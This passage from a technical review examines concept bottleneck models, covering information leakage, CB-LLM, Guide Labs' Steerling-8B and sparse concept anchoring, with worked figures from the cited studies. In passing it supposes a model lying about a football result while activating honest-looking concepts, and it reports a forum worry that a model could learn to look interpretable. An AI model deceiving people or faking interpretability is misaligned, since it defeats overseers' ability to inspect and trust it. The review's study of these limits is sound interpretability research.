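Training encourages this arrangement because it can lower the total loss. If the score is 1 for every bird, the concept loss is zero but the task loss is 0.69, the loss from guessing between two species. With scores of 0.62 and 0.68, the average concept loss is 0.43 and the task loss is almost zero, so leakage lowers the total whenever λ is below 1.6. Raising λ doesn't solve the problem, because scores of 0.95 and 0.99 can carry the same information at a concept loss of only 0.03, which lowers the total until λ reaches about 22.

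Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, observed something similar in trained models. Leakage fell as λ rose, but it levelled off above zero. When λ was above about 10, the models began to do worse at the task or to leak more. To measure leakage, they compare how much a predicted concept ĉ and the true concept c each reveal about the answer y:

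CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

CTL stands for concepts-task leakage. I is mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. In the crow example, the true concept provides no information about the species and the score provides all of it, so CTL is 1, its maximum. A second measure covers leakage between concepts, as when a score for wing colour also contains information about beak shape.

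Leakage can be invisible in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, and both got every concept and every answer right. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true values, one model's accuracy stayed at 100% and the other's fell to about 33%.

In both models, every answer passed through the named variables, and editing those variables could change the answer. Putting a variable on the path to the output guarantees that it has a causal role, but not that its name accurately describes the information it carries. In Madsen and colleagues' terms, the architecture provides causal faithfulness, but semantic faithfulness still has to be tested.

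### Leakage in real models

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by training models to grade arthritis from knee X-rays with only one concept each. Predicting the grade from the true value of a single concept gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Joint bottleneck models with one concept had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten. The value labelled "bone spurs", for example, evidently encoded much of what the X-ray showed about arthritis.

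Sequential and independent models performed much more like the true concept, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only scheme that works as intended. But when the researchers mapped which pixels influenced each concept in independently trained bird models, "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and "leg colour" did not depend on the leg. They acknowledge that the mapping methods may be partly responsible. The labels may be too, because if all birds of a species have the same recorded leg colour, a model can predict it by recognising the species.

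Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential training also leaks information. They trained a network to answer "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?" about handwritten digits, using a dataset with no fours or fives, so the true answer was always no. They then froze this network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. The second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

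No one had trained the first network to pass on whether a digit is odd or even. But its score for "is it a 4?" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, and this distance varies with the digit's shape. A second network can use that variation to tell odd digits from even ones, even though none of the images is a 4.

Bottleneck models can also make accurate predictions from meaningless concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of images, used the side each image fell on as a "concept", and again tried to predict odd and even. Predictions from the scores for 100 such concepts were 92% accurate, compared with 99% for a network given the pixels. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a bottleneck model's concepts matter for the task.

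Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the concept list included only two of them. A network given the true values of those two was right 75% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.875. A joint bottleneck with the same two concepts reached an AUROC of 0.999, so its scores must have contained information about the third fact. Parisini and colleagues found that removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

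They describe how this could harm a patient. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy using concepts such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of those concepts. The model may learn to encode signs of spread in its score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the model's information about spread as well.

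### Hard concepts

The simplest fix is to round each score to 0 or 1 before it reaches f. In the crow example, both 0.62 and 0.68 become 1, so the hidden signal disappears. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the answer. The unrounded scores gave high accuracy, and rounding reduced it to about 50%, as expected with unrelated concepts.

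Rounding discards the model's uncertainty about each concept, along with anything useful that the list omits, but it doesn't make the concepts meaningful. When Mahinpei and colleagues rounded their 100 random concepts, accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, still far above chance. Each rounded concept answered only its own arbitrary question, but 100 yes-or-no answers together can describe a simple image fairly well.

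### Side channels for unnamed information

Another approach is a hybrid model, which adds a side channel u for the missing information and computes the answer as f(ĉ, u). Mahinpei and colleagues tried this with one spare variable for their missing third fact, but the variable did not reliably capture that fact, and the named concepts kept leaking information. Koh and colleagues had already noted that u may also carry information about a named concept, so correcting the concept alone may not have the intended effect.

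*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that a better loss can solve the correction problem, and that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the loss, which is the task loss computed with every named concept set to its true value. This trains f to give good answers after a correction. Using only 22 of the bird concepts, he compared a hybrid with 500 unnamed variables to an independently trained bottleneck.

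The hybrid identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for the bottleneck. Both models predicted the named concepts about equally well, and corrections improved the hybrid's accuracy. The hybrid also used the concepts in a similar way to the bottleneck. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five variables with the largest weights in each model, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two ordinary bottlenecks trained from different random starts shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained without the extra loss term shared only 2.0 with the bottleneck.

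He calls this benign leakage. When the concept list is incomplete, a bottleneck without leakage can't fully explain the right answer either, and it is much less accurate. If both models offer a partial explanation and both accept corrections, he sees no reason to choose the less accurate one.

This is a good argument if the model is meant to help a birdwatcher or a radiologist. It is weaker if someone wants to use the bottleneck to rule out a hidden reason for an answer. Most of the 26-point gap in accuracy must come from information outside the 22 concepts, and nobody can tell from the hybrid what that information is. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leaked information can include misleading shortcuts, but he treats this as a general problem of neural networks and does not try to address it.

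### Vector-valued concepts

Concept embedding models give each concept more room by representing it as a vector. For each input and each concept, the network computes one vector c⁺ for "present", another vector c⁻ for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. It passes on the mixture

p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

A person corrects the concept by setting p to 1 or 0. But the network computes both vectors from the image, so they can contain almost any information about it. Parisini and colleagues point to an experiment in which removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left these models' accuracy essentially unchanged.

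These models often respond well to corrections, but Parisini and colleagues suggest they could do so without using the concepts properly. Training includes random corrections, which always select the vector for the true value, so the network can learn to put more information about the answer in that vector than in the other one. Correcting a concept would then help because it selects the more informative vector, whether or not f makes much use of the concept. The researchers detected this pattern on two of five datasets.

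*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared leakage in several designs, with one training run each. The leakage score, CTL, was 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, 0.098 for a vector-valued one and 0.108 for a probabilistic one. A fourth design scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its accuracy doesn't depend on extra information in them. A low leakage score therefore doesn't prove that the concepts explain the answer.

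### Concepts and labels from other models

Labelling thousands of images by hand is expensive, so many recent bottlenecks get their concepts from a language model. The language model receives only the class names and proposes descriptions for each. A model trained on images and text, such as CLIP, then scores how well each description matches each image.

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) found a basic flaw in many of these models. When they replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law, the models still reached more than 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

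This happens because two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one. If an image's activation vector is h, the concept layer computes W_c h and the answer layer computes W_f W_c h, so the middle step restricts very little when there are enough concepts. For example, suppose h has two entries, h₁ and h₂, and two nonsense concepts have the scores a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₁ − h₂. The answer layer can recover h₁ as (a + b)/2 and h₂ as (a − b)/2, which lets it bypass the concepts and work directly with the activations. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) shows that random concepts are very likely to preserve what a linear classifier needs once their number is on the order of the dimension of h. It proposes arranging the concepts in a tree of smaller decisions, which multiplies the number of random concepts needed by the number of decision points.

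Tapli and colleagues instead put a ReLU inside the concept layer, so the two steps no longer collapse into one. Using irrelevant concepts then lowers accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 percentage points, to roughly 60%. That is an improvement, but guessing would give 1%, so a good deal of information still gets through.

The repaired model reached 85.5% accuracy with relevant concepts and some extra training to imitate an unrestricted classifier, which reached 91.3%. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, the repaired model reached 35.4% and the unrestricted one 47.3%. Using a stronger image model almost closed the gap on ImageNet100, where the scores were 96.1% and 96.6%. Tapli and colleagues caution that the models trained by imitation still need to be checked for leakage.

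### Concept bottlenecks in language models

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to text with a design called CB-LLM. The first version classifies texts. ChatGPT proposes a few hundred concepts for each dataset, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews, and a sentence-embedding model scores how well each text matches each concept. A small language model, RoBERTa, learns to reproduce these scores, and a linear layer uses its predicted scores to classify the text.

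| Dataset | CB-LLM, original scores | CB-LLM, "corrected" scores | Ordinary RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| News topics (AGnews) | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The corrected version matches ordinary RoBERTa, but the correction uses each training text's true class. ChatGPT proposed each concept for a particular class, and Sun and colleagues set the concept's score to zero in every training text from another class. If a positive review complains about prices, its label for "overpriced" becomes zero. The neuron therefore learns something closer to "a negative review that mentions high prices". Sun and colleagues describe this as removing errors made by the embedding model, and it probably does remove some. But it also adds information about the class to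 the concept labels, and a leakage score that treated those labels as correct would not detect it.

Human raters gave the neurons an average of 4.1 out of 5 for how well their names matched the texts that activated them most, compared with 2.8 for an earlier method. This check would not reveal positive reviews on which the "overpriced" neuron should have activated but didn't. Sun and colleagues also switched off that neuron, which changed the predictions for 2,726 Yelp reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of those reviews complained about prices, so the name was mostly right, but the neuron apparently also affected predictions for reviews with no such complaint.

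The second version generates text, using Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. No short list of concepts could determine every next word, so Sun and colleagues added a side channel. To keep the named concepts out of this channel, they trained a linear classifier to detect them there and trained the channel to make the classifier fail. When they steered the model by setting one concept neuron high and the others to zero, the generated text matched the chosen concept 76–95% of the time, compared with 21–69% without this adversarial training. However, the channel may still contain the concepts in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

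It is unclear how much capability the model loses. Sun and colleagues found that its text was less predictable to another copy of Llama 3 than text from an ordinary fine-tuned model on three of the four datasets. They consider the differences too small to matter, since text that is not fluent scores far worse. But fluency is weak evidence that the model can still reason or recall facts. The named concepts were only the datasets' own categories, at most 14 per model, so the unnamed channel handled nearly all of the language. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, which has about 33,000 named concepts, is a much more ambitious attempt to rely less on that channel.

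## A language model trained with 33,000 named concepts

Guide Labs fixed a vocabulary of 33,732 concepts before it trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Most concept bottleneck models learn a single task from a few thousand labelled examples. A general-purpose model needs concept labels for its entire training text, which is far too much for people to label.

### Labelling over a trillion tokens

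Guide Labs automated the job with a system called Atlas. Madsen and colleagues split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, each a few sentences long. A language model gave every chunk free-form tags such as "video games" or "informative", producing about 14 million different tags. A clustering algorithm grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog". Language models then discarded the incoherent groups, named the rest and merged near-duplicates. The final list is almost all subjects, plus about 80 labels for tone, 38 for demographic groups and eight related to alignment.

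A smaller model learned to apply these labels and annotated 11 billion chunks, or about 1.5 trillion tokens. Its labels are rough. A language model rated them 2.94 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means that the concept is at least minimally present. Each label applies to a whole chunk, so it doesn't show which words express the concept, and a missing label doesn't mean that the concept is absent.

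Madsen and colleagues tested whether the concepts meant anything to people. For 100 concepts, they showed raters only the words most typical of the text carrying each label. The raters found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and judged 17% incoherent or noisy. In a second test, on 34 concepts, raters who didn't know where the names came from gave the automatic Atlas names 3.98 out of 5 and human-written names 3.50. The automatic names are evidently as good as human ones, although some of the concepts are not coherent enough to name well.

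### Splitting a score into contributions

Steerling is a diffusion language model. It fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64, whereas most language models write one token at a time. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because a model trained on masked text learns to treat a mask as missing information, so researchers can mask an input word to measure its influence. The concept layer also works in ordinary language models.

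It sits after the last of Steerling's 32 transformer layers. At that point, each token has an activation vector h of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would now compute a score for every possible output token y by multiplying h with a learned vector W_y. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a sum of named concepts. Each has a learned direction Kᵢ and an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1. The second part, û, is a similar sum over 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unknown concepts are active for each token. Because the last step is linear, the score splits in the same way:

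score(y) = Σᵢ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Suppose the model is scoring the word "match". The sports concept has an activation of 0.8, and its direction multiplied by W_y gives 2.5, so it contributes 2.0. Law contributes 0.7, the unknown concepts 1.1 and the residual 0.2, so the total score is 4.0. Removing sports while keeping everything else fixed lowers the score by exactly 2.0.

The effect on the text depends on how much sports contributes to the scores of the other words. If "court" has a score of 3.0, of which sports contributes 0.1, then removing sports leaves "match" at 2.0 and "court" at 2.9, so "court" now scores higher. If sports had contributed 1.9 to "court", its score would have fallen to 1.1 and "match" would still have scored higher.

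The condition that everything else stays fixed matters because the residual is defined as h − k̂ − û. If the layer recalculated the residual after the edit, its contribution would rise from 0.2 to 2.2 and the score would return to 4.0. Before any edit, the three parts add up to h whatever the concept directions are, so a random direction labelled "sports" would give an equally exact decomposition. Error terms make Anthropic's attribution graphs add up in the same way.

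During normal use, one could delete the concept layer, pass h straight to the output and get the same text, so the layer isn't, strictly speaking, a bottleneck. In this respect it resembles a probe, but Guide Labs trained the rest of the model together with it, in ways meant to make the output depend on the concepts.

### Four losses and a schedule of true labels

The training objective adds up four losses. The first is the usual one for predicting masked tokens. The second compares the named concepts' activations with the Atlas labels. Since a label only indicates that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, the model combines its activations for that concept over the chunk's masked tokens:

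P(concept in chunk) = 1 − (1 − k at token 1)(1 − k at token 2)…

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.93. A high activation on one token is enough to match the label, and the model has to learn which token that should be.

The third loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce whatever is left of h after subtracting the labelled concepts. The fourth penalises correlation between the named and unknown parts, so that the unknown concepts don't duplicate the named ones. It measures only linear correlation, so it could miss non-linear duplication.

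The first loss also creates an incentive for leakage. To counter this, Guide Labs replaced the predicted activations with the Atlas labels, all the time at first and half the time by the middle of pretraining. It then phased the labels out during "mid-training", a shorter final run on 150 billion tokens, because no labels are available when people use the model. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, phasing them out completely during pretraining didn't reduce capability, but the concepts matched their names less well, scoring about 2.6 out of 5 compared with 3.7.

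Training also switched off the residual at random, 10% of the time in pretraining and 30% in mid-training, to discourage the model from relying on it. This seems to have worked. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks.

Training without a residual reduced performance much more. In another 1.5-billion-parameter trial, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, levelled off at about 31% without a residual and 36% with one, where guessing gives 25%. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual, partly because they didn't know how this reduction would change in larger models. A true bottleneck would therefore probably have made Steerling less capable, though nobody knows by how much.

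### Conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues set five conditions that a model must meet to count as inherently interpretable. Three concern a concept's causal role:

- Nativeness: the concept is part of the computation that produces the output.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts the effect of an edit to within a stated tolerance.
- Validity: the edit is of a kind that the model encountered in training.

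The other two concern what people are told about it:

- Interpretation: the name accurately describes what the concept encodes.
- Coverage: the listed concepts account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the rest.

In the "match" example, the predicted and actual drops are both 2.0, so they agree exactly regardless of what the concept named "sports" encodes.

Guide Labs steers the model by adding a concept's direction to the activations in several transformer layers before the concept layer. After pretraining, about a third of concepts, generally rarer ones, never activated, however strong the steering, because the model hadn't been trained on such edits. Four short phases of mid-training trained it to respond. Steering improved from 1.02 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines how clearly the text expresses the concept and how well it reads. Asking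 for the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 before mid-training. The exact arithmetic doesn't predict the results of this kind of steering, because the added direction passes through non-linear layers before reaching the concept layer.

To measure coverage, Madsen and colleagues use "concept contribution":

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

Steerling's average is 0.876, but the measure pools named and unknown concepts. In the "match" example it equals (2.7 + 1.1)/4.0, or 0.95. If the named concepts had contributed 0.1 and the unknown ones 3.7, it would still be 0.95, even though nearly all of the score would come from concepts without names. The 0.876 average means that the residual contributes little, but it doesn't measure how much of the output a person could trace to named concepts.

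To measure interpretation, a language model rated how well each concept's name matched the words that the concept's direction promotes most. The average was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means that some words fit but many are off-topic. The ratings are useful evidence about a concept's effect on the output, but they wouldn't detect leakage, because a sports concept that promotes "league" and "goalkeeper" would score well even if its activation also depended on something unrelated.

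A third measure, Steerling's concept loss of 0.002, is weak evidence that the model recognises its concepts. The Atlas annotator assigned only about eight of the 33,732 concepts to each chunk in its held-out test, so a detector that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002. The release announcement reports better evidence, an AUROC of 0.962 on text Steerling hadn't been trained on.

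Even if all these numbers were perfect, they would describe only the last step of the computation. The concept layer can show that the sports concept raised the score of "match", but not why the 32 layers below activated that concept. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the whole model is understandable, and they acknowledge that their concepts mostly describe what a text is about. This seriously limits the concepts' use in detecting deception, because a model that lies about a football result could activate the same ones as a model that reports it honestly.

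### Does the cost stay fixed?

Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models to measure how much capability the concept layer costs. Two were ordinary left-to-right language models, with and without the layer, and two were diffusion models, with and without it. For each of four compute budgets, they trained models of several sizes, fitted a curve to find the size with the lowest loss, and then fitted a power law through the four lowest points:

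loss = a × compute^α

They also fitted a second formula, with separate terms for model size and amount of data, to estimate the loss that would remain with unlimited compute.

| Family | Compute budgets (operations) | Exponent α (90% interval) | Loss with unlimited compute (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
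| Diffusion | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

An exponent of −0.060 means that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 13%, and an exponent of −0.070 means a reduction of about 15%. The concept models improve faster with compute, whereas a concept layer that raised the loss by a fixed percentage would leave the exponent unchanged. Taken literally, the exponents imply that the concept models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones. The estimates for unlimited compute also favor the concept models, but their intervals are too wide to make the comparison very useful.

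Madsen and colleagues are skeptical of the steeper exponents. The concept library is the same size in every model, so it accounts for about 89% of the parameters in the smallest concept model but only about 4% in Steerling. They think that devoting such a large share to the library makes the small models unusually weak, and that the curve looks steep because this share shrinks as the models grow.

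This explanation is plausible, but it makes the main claim harder to establish. The burden of the library might shrink with model size while the penalty for organising activations around concepts grows. The measured loss combines the two effects, so the first could hide the second.

The matched comparison also spans a smaller range of compute than the "three orders of magnitude" in the paper's abstract. The largest budget was about 17 times the smallest for the ordinary models and 31 times for the concept models. Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest budget in the study, and Guide Labs did not train an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model without concepts to compare it with.

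Steerling does test whether small concept models predict the performance of a large one. The second formula predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72, so the model gave the correct tokens about 10% less probability, on average, than predicted. The simple power law did much worse, predicting 2.25. These results suggest developers can roughly forecast a concept model's performance. The results don't show how much better a model without the layer would have been.

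Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) gave earlier evidence of a fixed performance penalty in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. They trained matched models with and without concepts at three sizes, and each pair's benchmark scores nearly coincided throughout training. Their fitted lines were almost parallel, and they described interpretability as a "fixed tax". But their models had no residual, and the later trial found that leaving it out hurt performance, so the two sets of results are hard to reconcile.

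None of these experiments showed a performance penalty that grows with compute, which is encouraging for supporters of imposed structure. But the experiments are too limited to rule out a growing penalty at the scale of Steerling, let alone that of the strongest current models. Training a matched 8-billion-parameter model without concepts would be the most useful next experiment.

### Benchmarks and training problems

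Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about 11% lower than the 57.8% average of six open models of similar size, each trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute. It beat Llama 2 7B, which scored 48.2%, but trailed OLMo 2 7B, which scored 67.3%. The gap was wider after training to follow instructions, when Steerling averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, compared with 45.4% for five similar models. Instruction training also nearly doubled the measured overlap between named and unknown concepts.

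These comparisons can't show how much the concept layer hurts performance, because the other models also differ in architecture and training data. Some of Steerling's weakness came from mistakes unrelated to concepts. Its pretraining data contained too little mathematics and code, and the training schedule masked more and more of the text until the model had too little context to learn from. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Mid-training repaired much of this damage, raising the score from 30% to 46%.

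The masking schedule had looked slightly better than the alternative in a small trial, and its harm became apparent only in the full run. The named and unknown concepts also began to overlap much more in that run, which the small trials hadn't shown either. Both results are a reason for caution about the extrapolations from small models to large ones.

### Outside tests and objections

*Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024), an essay updated after Steerling's release, reports that suppressing the relevant concepts cut the model's harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, more than fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled examples did. This would be a strong practical argument for named concepts, but the essay gives few details of the test.

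An independent test was less favourable. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, asked Steerling to identify patients who needed urgent care. It recognised 47 of 132 urgent cases written by a physician and missed the other 85. For each case, they selected the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between recognised and missed cases of that kind, and tried setting them to various values. The best setting, which oddly turned these concepts off, corrected 17 of the 85 misses but made 25 of the 47 correct answers wrong. Turning off random concepts corrected 26 misses and made 29 correct answers wrong. The difference between the two results could easily be due to chance.

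Basu and colleagues also tried post-hoc methods on Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. In one, they steered the model along the difference between its average activations on cases it recognised and cases it missed. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of 79 misses and made only 4 of 65 correct answers wrong. Steering with a sparse autoencoder had no effect.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Steerling. Only about 8% of its concepts are medical, although Basu and colleagues call the library medical. They used the base model, which Guide Labs hadn't trained to follow instructions. They also set the concept activations directly, whereas mid-training had prepared the model for directions added in earlier layers. And they seem to have generated the answers with some randomness, so some would have changed without any steering. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone hoping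 to correct a model by editing concepts with suitable names.

A sceptical forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects to training a model on the same concepts that people will use to inspect it. It warns that the model could learn to look interpretable while its concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. If "decisions" means output scores, the warning is wrong, because each concept's contribution to a score can be calculated and removed. It is more convincing for decisions made in the layers below the concept layer. Those layers could compute an answer from information that never appears among the concepts, while the concept layer still produces a sensible list of topics.

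Other researchers have begun to use Steerling's concept contributions in their own work. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough* examined how the contributions changed when examples in the prompt made the model more overconfident about medical questions.

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) reports that the largest changes were in concepts for procedures and general reasoning, and that medical concepts played a smaller part. The researchers took the contributions and their names as given, so a misnamed concept would have misled them too.

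## Fixing the position of chosen concepts during training

Guide Labs had to label about 1.5 trillion tokens to give Steerling-8B its named concepts. But an alignment researcher may care about only a few concepts, such as deception or knowledge of dangerous viruses, and may be happy to let training organise the rest. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) proposes choosing a direction in latent space for a concept before training, then using a small number of labelled examples to pull the concept towards it. Anyone who later wants to suppress or delete the concept should know where to find it without needing a probe or a dictionary.

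### The penalties and a worked example

The method divides each activation vector by its length, which puts every vector on a sphere of radius 1. Only a vector's direction can then carry information, and the dot product of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. Training minimises the model's ordinary loss plus a weighted sum of penalties. In the table, z is a normalised activation vector and v is the anchor, a fixed vector of length 1.

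| Penalty | Formula | Examples it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | average of (z·z′)¹⁰⁰ over pairs of examples | all |
| Anchor | 1 − z·v | labelled |
| Subspace | sum of the squared coordinates outside a chosen set of dimensions | labelled |
| Anti-anchor | max(0, z·v) | all |
| Anti-subspace | sum of the squared coordinates inside a chosen set of dimensions | all |

The separation penalty keeps vectors from bunching together. Because of its high exponent, a pair with a cosine of 0.99 adds 0.37 to the penalty, while a pair with a cosine of 0.9 adds almost nothing.

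Suppose the anchor for "red" is v = (1, 0, 0, 0) and an example labelled "red" has the vector z = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). Then z·v is 0.6 and the anchor penalty is 0.4, which falls to zero as the vector turns towards the anchor. The subspace penalty is for concepts that need more than one dimension, such as hue, which is circular. If the chosen set is the first two dimensions, z lies within it, so the penalty is zero. The last two penalties repel vectors instead of attracting them. With the first dimension as the chosen set, the anti-subspace penalty for z is 0.6², or 0.36, whether or not the example has a label.

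Fraser and Wielopolski remove a concept in two ways. Suppression subtracts the part of the vector that points along the anchor while the model is running:

z − (z·v)v = (0, 0.8, 0, 0)

Weight ablation permanently zeroes the weights that write to the first dimension and those that read from it. The model then normalises its vectors, which stretches what is left back to length 1, giving (0, 1, 0, 0).

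### Deleting red

Fraser and Wielopolski tested the method on small autoencoders that compress a colour's red, green and blue values into four or five numbers and rebuild the colour from them. They trained 60 networks for each experiment, changing only the random seed. To imitate imperfect labelling, they gave pure red its label only 8% of the time and labelled similar colours less often. Each network received about 83 "red" labels among 96,064 training samples, or 0.09%. However, the samples were repeated draws from a grid of only 512 colours, so about 15 of those labels went to pure red. A concept in a language model would appear in far more varied forms.

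The table gives the increase in mean squared error after each intervention. The first design uses only attraction, and the second adds repulsion.

| Colour | First design, suppression | First design, ablation | Second design, suppression | Second design, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

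Suppressing pure red leaves the decoder with an almost empty vector. If the decoder then produced a medium grey, the error would be 0.25. Ablation leaves only the tiny values in the other dimensions, which normalisation scales up to full length, so the output should be an arbitrary colour with an average error of 0.33. These figures are predictions that depend on what the decoder does, although Fraser and Wielopolski call them theoretical bounds. A decoder that always produced black would also give an error of 0.33.

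In the first design, ablation destroyed cyan as thoroughly as red. Cyan is the opposite of red, so the network had placed it near (−1, 0, 0, 0), and zeroing the first dimension removes negative values too. Suppression left cyan intact because it acted only on vectors within 90 degrees of red, as the code for *Experiment 2.4.1* shows.

The second design pushes all colours away from the first dimension, and especially from the direction opposite red. This repulsion is strong early in training, to clear the space, and then fades while the anchor pulls red in. *Experiment 2.9* describes an earlier, failed version in which ablation removed far more than red. Fraser suspected that the penalties had imposed more constraints than the small network could satisfy. The final version adds a fifth latent dimension and extra hidden layers.

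The networks in the table are more selective than average. Fraser and Wielopolski measured selectivity as the share of the variation in error across colours that a power of each colour's similarity to red could explain. Across the 60 runs, it averaged 0.95 for suppression in the first design (standard deviation 0.02) and 0.86 for ablation in the second (standard deviation 0.15). From each set, they shortlisted the runs that no other run beat overall on selectivity, reconstruction and organisation of the latent space, and displayed the most selective, which scored 0.99 and 0.98. A developer who can afford to train a large model only once can't choose the best of 60, so the spread matters more than the displayed result.

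Fraser (2026), in *Concept Control in Transformers with Sparse Concept Anchoring*, reports that he later solved the problem of variation between seeds by specifying where ablation should redirect the deleted concept. That would also help with the arbitrary outputs. Deletion may also leave a trace. An ablated network still produces unusually short vectors for red before normalisation, and Fraser and Wielopolski warn that an attacker might use this to discover what is missing.

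The networks reconstructed colours almost perfectly before any intervention, so anchoring did not visibly reduce accuracy. It did make training longer and more laborious. Fraser and Wielopolski found no fixed set of penalty weights that worked, so they watched the latent space form and adjusted the schedule by hand, which would be expensive with a large language model.

### How far the geometry predicts side effects

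Fraser's essay *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* (2026) presents anchoring as one of the few methods whose side effects researchers can bound from geometry before they intervene. Suppression removes a component of length z·v. If the decoder is roughly linear, the output changes in proportion to that length, so the squared error grows in proportion to (z·v)². An orange with a cosine of 0.6 to the anchor should therefore have 36% of the error of pure red. The errors in the network shown in the essay followed this pattern closely.

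But the argument also assumes that a colour's cosine with the anchor matches its similarity to red, which Fraser and Wielopolski acknowledge is an empirical result of training, not a mathematical identity. For ablation, the errors followed the cube of similarity, and they have only a hypothesis about why. Researchers would still have to measure the side effects in a language model, because non-linear layers would come after the edit, as they do when Guide Labs steers Steerling.

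### Concept whitening and other predecessors

Rudin, who argued against explaining black boxes after training, helped develop an earlier way to give concepts fixed positions. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replace a normalisation layer in an image classifier with a module that computes

Qᵀ W(z − μ)

Here μ is the average activation vector. The matrix W rescales and mixes the dimensions so that each has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. Q is a rotation, and any rotation leaves the dimensions uncorrelated. The freedom to choose any rotation prevented disentangled autoencoders from finding the right axes, but here the method uses it to adjust Q every 20 batches so that labelled examples of each concept score highly on that concept's axis.

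Chen and colleagues installed the module in four pretrained classifiers and trained them for one more pass through the data. Accuracy on Places365, a dataset of scenes, stayed within one percentage point of the original. In one classifier, the average cosine between images of different concepts was 0.05 with the module and 0.74 without it. It was also about 0.74 in a network trained without whitening to recognise the same concepts in its first few dimensions. Labels alone therefore did not separate the concepts. Decorrelation alone does not guarantee readable axes either, and can make neurons less readable.

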